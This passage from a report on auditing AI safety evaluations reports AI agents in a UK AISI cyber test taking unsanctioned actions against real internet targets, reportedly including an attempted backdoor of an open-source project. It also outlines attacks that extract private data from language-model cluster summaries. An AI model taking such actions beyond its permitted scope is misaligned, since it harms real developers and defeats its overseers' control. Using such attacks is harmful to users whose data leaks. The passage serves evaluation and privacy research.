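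### What AISI disclosed about its own incident

AISI had an incident in its own tests the same month. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the institute had run one cyber evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

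AISI disclosed the dates, number of runs and main settings, and published a technical report summarising each case. It also warned readers not to treat the 19 actions as independent, because most belonged to a few related chains. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that 17 against two compares counts rather than rates, since the report doesn't establish that AISI tested the two models under matching conditions. Counting affected runs gives 8% (ten of 122), while dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16% and make the behaviour look twice as widespread.

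Security monitoring, rather than a language model reading transcripts, first alerted AISI to the activity. The institute then scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The size of such a scan is not very informative without error rates, because a false-positive rate of only 1% would produce about 400 false alarms in 40,000 harmless runs. Counting flags also cannot explain why Mythos 5 acted as it did, which AISI investigated in a follow-up in October.

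### Confidential and hazardous transcripts

Few evaluators can publish their transcripts in full. A record of a cyber test may contain a working attack, the names of real people or a company's trade secrets. METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. In return, METR could state whether the cuts mattered, and it wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

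Such a statement is useful, but readers have to take it on trust. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. According to The Decoder, METR concedes that a full independent investigation of an incident could take weeks or months.

Publishing cluster summaries in place of transcripts can still leak identifying details. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic chats and clustered them. When the summaries quoted example chats, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 chats and deleting recognisable strings reduced the measured leaks to zero, but this result is less reassuring because the deletion rules included patterns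 for the planted strings themselves. The safeguards also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, and in a safety test the small clusters may matter most.

Summaries that a language model writes in its own words can also leak private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats mixed with real chats on other subjects. They played an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom and could add chats to the collection. The cluster summaries then revealed the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The language model that checks Clio's summaries for private details was unreliable and missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often in larger collections.

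Anthropic opened Clio to some outside researchers in a pilot in August 2026 and reported that an independent audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who know a study's design and add chats to exploit it. In a safety test, the evaluator starts every run, so an attacker would have fewer opportunities. But agents with internet access bring outside text into their transcripts, and an attacker could write that text to manipulate the summaries.

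An audit needs verbatim passages, but these are the records that leak most easily, so the practical answer is to give different people different access. Most of the records an outsider needs contain no transcript text. These include the sampling rule, the model versions, the counts, the results of every configuration and the error rates. The evaluator can publish them, along with a label for each transcript under a random code. The evaluator can usually publish prompts and codebooks too, after removing any sensitive examples.

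The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later gets access can then confirm that the files haven't changed. If the transcripts must stay on site, the auditor can carry out the six steps there and publish the resulting numbers. For the fourth step, the evaluator can run another developer's downloadable model on its own machines, so no transcript has to go to an outside company.
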